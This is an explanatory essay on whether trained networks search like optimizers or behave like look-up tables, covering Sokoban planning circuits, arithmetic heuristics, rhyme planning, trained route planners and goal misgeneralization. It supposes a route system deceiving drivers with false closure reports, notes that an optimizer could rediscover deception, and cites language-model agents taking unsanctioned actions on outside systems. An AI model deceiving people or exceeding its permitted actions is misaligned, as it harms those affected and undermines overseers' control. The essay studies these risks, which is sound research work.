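1. The network marks the first squares of possible paths next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. It extends these paths a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Connections for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it cannot continue.
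3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a path that runs into an obstacle and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative develop.
4. When paths in different directions compete for the same square, each weakens the others until only the strongest remains.

To check that the path channels mattered, the researchers erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing this to the 37 other channels reduced the share by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers also tested step 4 on a level with two equally good paths. When they removed the connections through which the two directions weaken each other, both paths stayed active and the network did not settle on either. Four other networks, trained from different random starting points,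 had the same kinds of connection.

The agent is not a look-up table of its training data, because it solves levels that were not in that data, but it is harder to say whether it is an optimizer. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted results and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not do this, because they had found neither several plans at once nor a value for each plan. The 2025 paper, which reported the competing paths, called the network an example of a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. In the slides of a later talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues repeat the claim but say that they can identify only "sort of a value function".

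The competing paths are good evidence of internal search, because the network generates alternatives and one of them wins. Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an objective represented explicitly inside the system, and the evidence for that is weaker. The route planner for the five towns adds up the length of each route and compares the totals, but in the Sokoban network the values that decide between paths do not depend on length. The researchers think that a separate output, which estimates the agent's future score, counts the squares on the planned paths. Shorter paths usually win because they are the first to connect a box with a target, and Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The positive values spreading from the targets could be interpreted as representing the objective, or the network could be described as having a procedure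 that usually finds short paths without representing that goal.

Either way, gradient descent assembled a search in this network from parts that are useless separately, which had been in doubt. The network's design made this easier. Its layers run repeatedly, so it can use one extension step many times, and their connections link neighbouring squares, as moves in the game do. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without such repetition.

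### Arithmetic with many small rules

Language models provide the best evidence for heuristics. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models trained on ordinary text, with no special training in arithmetic, answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =". The researchers used activation patching to find the components that affected the answers, then replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the components they had identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic, and the results for the other models were similar.

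Within these components, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce correct answers. A neuron here is a single activation. The researchers plotted each neuron's strength for every pair of numbers and found that many responded to simple patterns. One was active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the probability of every answer in that range. If another neuron raised the probability of every answer ending in 8, both neurons would favour only 158, 168 and 178, and further patterns could separate these three. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as heuristics of this kind. They call the method a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work side by side, in no particular order.

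The model had enough capacity to memorize a table of sums. If both numbers and their sum lie between 0 and 1,000, there are about 500,000 additions, and storing the answers takes about 5 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold about 29 billion bits. It may have learned heuristics instead because each one helps with many sums, including sums that never appear in the training text. The heuristics emerged early in training and gradually developed into their final form, so they did not replace an earlier method. In grokking, by contrast, an exact rule replaced memorized answers.

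The study has limitations that favour its conclusion. Nikankin and colleagues examined only problems that the models answered correctly. They drew up the types of heuristic by looking at the neurons' patterns, and counted a neuron as matching a type if the overlap exceeded 60%. More importantly, adding two numbers does not require comparing plans, so the study provides little evidence about tasks where search would help. It is still strong evidence that a network can do without both a table and a general procedure.

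In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a table inside a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the AI company Anthropic had released in October 2024. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two routes at the same time. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorized table of single-digit sums to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. The table is much like the one in Levesque's Book B, but the model does not carry digits as the book's reader would. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1.

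The entry for 6 and 9 also became active outside questions about addition, when the model predicted the publication year of a scientific article from the journal's volume number and when it predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement. One small table can serve all these tasks because other parts of the network determine when it is used.

### Words planned in advance

The same paper contains evidence of planning. A language model produces one token at a time, so it could write a rhyming poem by improvising until the last word of a line and then picking one that rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model with components that are easier to interpret, then used it to trace what led to "rabbit". Before the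 model wrote any of the second line, components for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

The researchers then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to write a line ending in "habit" instead, and the words before the rhyme changed too. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the new line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In the example they examined most closely, such a change affected the final word only if they made it at the line break, before the second line began.

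This shows that the model uses the planned word and doesn't just hold information about it. The two candidates also suggest a very small search, in which the model finds rhyming words and chooses one that fits the meaning. But choosing between two words is much simpler than comparing sequences of actions. Lindsey and colleagues also found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, since they say it gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They chose their published examples from these successes.

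Later work extended the result to other models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning for rhymes in 23 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. It counts a model as planning only if the model both represents the rhyme at the end of the first line and chooses words in the second line that lead towards it. A separate study, *Where's the Plan?* (2026), applies the distinction between readable plans and plans in use to the same task. It counts a set of activations as an active planning site only if replacing them with activations from a poem with a different rhyme makes the new line end in that rhyme.

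### Where the evidence of search comes from

According to the informal argument, training on varied and difficult tasks should favour search. Language models have by far the most varied training of the systems described here, yet the best evidence of search comes from an agent that plays only Sokoban. The argument can partly explain this, because every Sokoban level needs a different solution even though the rules never change, so an agent gains a lot from one procedure that works on all of them. But the procedure it learned extends paths across a grid, which wouldn't help it write a poem. So the result doesn't support the LessWrong reader's expectation that a system matching a powerful optimizer would also be powerful in many other domains.

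The lack of comparable evidence from language models may have more to do with the research than with the models. In Sokoban, a plan is a path on a grid, so researchers knew what to look for before they began. Nobody has a similar picture of a plan for writing a program or running a business. The experiments on language models also used tasks that take one short line to complete. A model that writes out its reasoning can compare alternatives in the text, over thousands of tokens, and a study of how the model chooses a single word would not detect that kind of search.

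## How a table and an optimizer differ on new inputs

Whether a system searches for its answers or looks them up makes little practical difference as long as the answers are the same. It matters on inputs that training did not cover. If the training data cover only 12 of the 20 questions about the five towns, training does not determine a table's other eight answers, while a planner with the right map gets all eight right.

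A complete table has an entry for every possible input, so the table and the planner can behave differently only if somebody alters one of them or tries to make it do something else.

### A closed road and a sixth town

Suppose the road between B and D closes. Until the planner receives a report of the closure, it keeps sending drivers down the closed road, as the table does. Once it has the report, it compares the remaining routes and sends a driver from A to E by way of C and D, a trip of 13 miles. The table of 20 next turns cannot use the report, and the closure makes seven of its entries wrong. It sends the driver from A to C and then to B, where it gives "D" however often the driver asks.

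The larger table, which is indexed by the input history, handles the closure as well as the planner does.

The planner has to be edited to handle a new town, because its map is part of the program and not an input. Suppose builders connect a sixth town, F, to A by a 1-mile road and to E by a 5-mile road. An engineer only has to add these two roads to the map, and the planner can answer all 30 questions about the six towns. The table of next turns lacks the ten answers that involve F, and four of its old entries are out of date. For example, the shortest route from A to E is now 6 miles, through F, but the table still directs drivers along the old 11-mile route.

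The rule "move one step along the line towards the destination" makes the same four mistakes, since it agrees with the table on all 20 old questions. It is easier to repair, because the shortest routes now all run around a ring, A–C–B–D–E–F, and the new rule could be "go the shorter way round". But following this rule means comparing two distances, which is a very small search.

### Robustness and retargetability

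The AI researcher Leo Gao has suggested in informal notes that people care about two properties when they ask whether something is an optimizer or a table. A system is robust if it reliably reaches its goal from a wide range of starting points. It is retargetable if someone could easily change it to reach a different goal.

Robustness depends only on behaviour, so a complete table is exactly as robust as the system it matches. Gao imagines a table that has had "galactic" amounts of reinforcement learning, enough to store the best action for every possible starting point. This table would be robust but not retargetable, while a table with only a little training would be neither. A large search is very retargetable, and its robustness depends on how hard it searches. Gao says a table is never robust with any normal amount of computing power, so the galactic table only shows that the two properties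 are distinct.

Retargetability depends on how the system works inside. Suppose drivers now want the route with the fewest roads, however long the trip. An engineer can make the planner count every road as one mile, and the same search then finds the new routes. In the table, the engineer has to find and correct five of the 20 entries. On the map of 10,000 towns, the planner needs the same small edit, but the table entries that need correcting are scattered among almost 100 million.

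The property is hard to define exactly because anyone can make a table do anything by rewriting it, so the definition has to allow only small changes. Gao considers measuring the size of a change by the length of the shortest instructions that turn a system with one goal into a system with another. But "train a new system from scratch on the new goal" is also a short instruction, so he suggests counting computing time as well. Likewise, the route table could be changed with the short instruction "run the planner with the new criterion on every question and write down the answers", but following it takes a lot of computing and requires a planner.

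According to Gao's notes, this difference affects how well filtering training data works. If developers removed every example of deception, a table would never deceive anyone, because it would have no entries for doing so. A sufficiently capable optimizer might still work out that deception would serve its goal, so filtering limits its behaviour only if it cannot rediscover what the developers removed.

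### Trained route planners

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried something like the closed road on real networks in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example listed a start, a destination and the turns between them, and the network learned to predict the next turn. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new start-destination pairs, so it was not a table of its training data.

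Vafa and colleagues then forced detours on the network by replacing some of its turns with random legal ones. The share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% with no detours to 69% when they replaced 1% of the turns, 8% when they replaced 10%, and zero when they replaced half. A search on the correct map would have found a valid route every time. Another network, which they had trained on random walks through the city, still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced three quarters of its turns.

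They concluded that none of these networks had recovered the street map. But in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a faithful map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's activations at least nine times out of ten. The network also used this information. When they changed the represented position to a different intersection next to the destination, the network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 test cases.

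Yet in a harsher test, which often forced the least likely legal turn, this network still made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides. Beckmann and colleagues traced the errors to overlap in how the network represents intersections. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, it sometimes confuses one intersection with another. Strengthening the representation of the correct position raised the share of successful rides from 63.1% to 71.9%. The shortest-route network had a much poorer map and completed none of the rides. Since a system with a good map may still mistake its position, a failure on new inputs is poor evidence that it lacks a model.

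The random-walk network can also be retargeted to some extent. It represents the direction from the taxi to the destination, and when the researchers set this "goal compass" to a direction of their choice, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves with a median error of about 18 degrees. The destination is an input, and training had already taught the network to head for different ones, which makes this result less impressive. The researchers came closer to changing the network's goal when they adjusted activations along a single direction in activation space, which could shift the network between wandering, as in its training data, and heading straight for the destination.

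### Searching for an answer and pursuing a goal

The route planner searches by evaluating routes on its map, but it does not try to get anyone to E. If the driver ignores its directions, it does nothing in response. A different system might choose its messages by whether the driver arrives early. Sending other drivers false reports of road closures could meet that criterion, since it would keep the road clear. Both systems compare candidates against a criterion, but only the second system's criterion concerns what happens in the world.

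Barnett relies on this distinction when he suggests that pursuing goals in the world is dangerous and searching for an answer is not. The reader who brought up the look-up table asked him about an argument, which the reader attributed to Yudkowsky, that a system that matched a powerful optimizer on some dataset would in practice also be a powerful optimizer in many other domains.

Barnett replied that a question-answering model given a strange question would either generalize and answer well or break and answer badly. He did not see why it would suddenly start trying to change the world. He made an exception for a model trained with reward over time to hold a good conversation. Its replies affect what the other person says next, so it would already be learning to influence the world. Unfamiliar inputs might lead it to use this ability for the wrong ends, or reveal a conflict between its goals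 and people's that had not shown up in training.

The two positions are partly compatible. The argument attributed to Yudkowsky is that competence will carry over to new domains, while Barnett's claim is about what a system will use its competence for. A model could be excellent at law, chemistry and navigation and still only answer questions about them. Anyone who argues that broad competence leads to danger also has to explain why the system's criterion would concern the world and not just the quality of an answer. Barnett's exception is one explanation, and experiments on agents that receive reward over time are directly relevant to it.

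### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

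This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains competent on new inputs but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In an ordinary failure, the system stops doing anything sensible. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so the agent could not learn from the reward which goal the researchers meant. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for goals that lead to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. The eight missing entries in the route table are also ambiguous, but each can be filled independently. An ambiguity between goals affects all new inputs together, because a system that goes right on one level will tend to go right on the next.

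Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. For a path τ that the system takes, they compare

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

The first is the probability of the path if the system is an agent pursuing some goal R, averaged over possible goals with prior weights η(R). The second is its probability if the system is a "device" that follows some fixed policy d, averaged over possible policies in the same way. If the reward is low but the first probability is higher than the second, they count the failure as goal misgeneralization.

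They tried this on a small grid. One policy always walked to the square where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that it was an agent. The probability was about 7% for another policy, which had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, much as a table built from the training data would. But the calculation uses only the paths, so a complete table that always led to the wrong square would also count as an agent.

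The CoinRun agent may not have been an optimizer either. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can occur without a learned optimizer, and that they did not demonstrate one. The rule "keep right and jump over things" might be enough to explain what the agent did. The agent also did not have one consistent goal. The part of its network that estimated future reward gave its highest estimate beside the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

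### How little data it takes to change the goal

A table needs a separate example for every entry, but an agent's goal can depend on a small share of its training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at collecting it wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them throughout the level. A table would have gained entries only for the situations in the levels with moved coins. The agents must have learned something more general about reaching objects, which a few examples could direct towards the coin.

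A few training examples that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute are sometimes not enough to stop an agent from learning the substitute. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and pursuing the substitute scores just as well as pursuing the intended goal on all but 1% of training levels. An agent that pursues the substitute then loses at most 0.01 points on average. If training stops whenever the average score is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may well stop with this agent. The same agent could then fail badly in a world where nearly every situation distinguishes the two goals.

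Their experiments used a mouse that had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, and with standard training the mouse learned to head for the corner unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese somewhere else. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% of levels with the cheese off the dish was enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that keep choosing the levels with the highest regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese and heads for the corner has the highest regret on levels with the cheese elsewhere, so it trains on those levels more often. With 1% of such levels available in the first maze, all of these methods taught the mouse to find the cheese.

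Their theorem guarantees that an ideal version of this training prevents the problem, but the practical versions sometimes failed. In a game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than standard training because it estimated the regret badly. All of them also need levels that distinguish the goals and a reward that is correct on those levels.

An agent may keep its old goal even when later training rewards a new one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze. Most of the agents were then trained to find a second object. They were still attracted to features of the first object, even features the second object lacked. Retraining therefore changes an agent's goal less reliably than editing the criterion changes a route planner's.

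The same experiments tested whether behaviour on new inputs is random. Brown and Young put the agents in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with shapes and a colour that no agent had met in training. Nothing in training determined which of the two objects an agent should choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score, fitted the scores to some of the pairs, and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although a simple rule such as "approach whatever looks most like the target" could produce this consistency without any comparison of plans.

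### How far competence carries over

These results support one part of the argument that the reader attributed to Yudkowsky, that a trained system does not pick its responses to new inputs at random. They give much less support to the part about many other domains, because the agents that stayed competent did so in new levels of the same game or new mazes of the same kind. None of them had to show an ability that training had not required.

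These agents also fit Barnett's view. He expects goal pursuit when an agent is rewarded for the results of a series of actions and each action affects what the agent observes next. All of these agents met that condition. None of them was a model that only answers questions, so they are not evidence against his claim that such a model would not begin to act on the world.

Language models provide a better test of whether behaviour spreads between domains. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier findings that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on a narrow subject such as harmful advice can make a language model misbehave much more broadly. A tendency to behave badly spreads in these cases, but the model already had its wide range of abilities from its original training. The findings therefore do not show that becoming a powerful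 optimizer in one domain makes a system powerful in others.

Barnett's prediction that a model will answer a strange question well or badly also doesn't explain why an answer might be bad. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. At first the model picked each character about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions when labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

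The model could still answer, but training had rewarded it for being Alice, and Alice refuses questions labelled B. Someone who saw only the refusals might conclude that the model had broken on an unfamiliar input. Barzdukas and colleagues built this behaviour in deliberately and do not claim that ordinary training produces behaviour this clear-cut. The experiment complicates Barnett's prediction, but their model only answered or refused, so it is not an example of a question-answering model that starts to act on the world.

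His exception for reward over time now covers many more systems than it might seem to. Brown and Young note that training for the most advanced models typically includes several stages, some using reinforcement learning, and developers increasingly use such models as agents for long tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, describes unsanctioned actions that language-model agents took on outside systems in 2026. These actions show goal-directed behaviour but do not establish what computation produced it.
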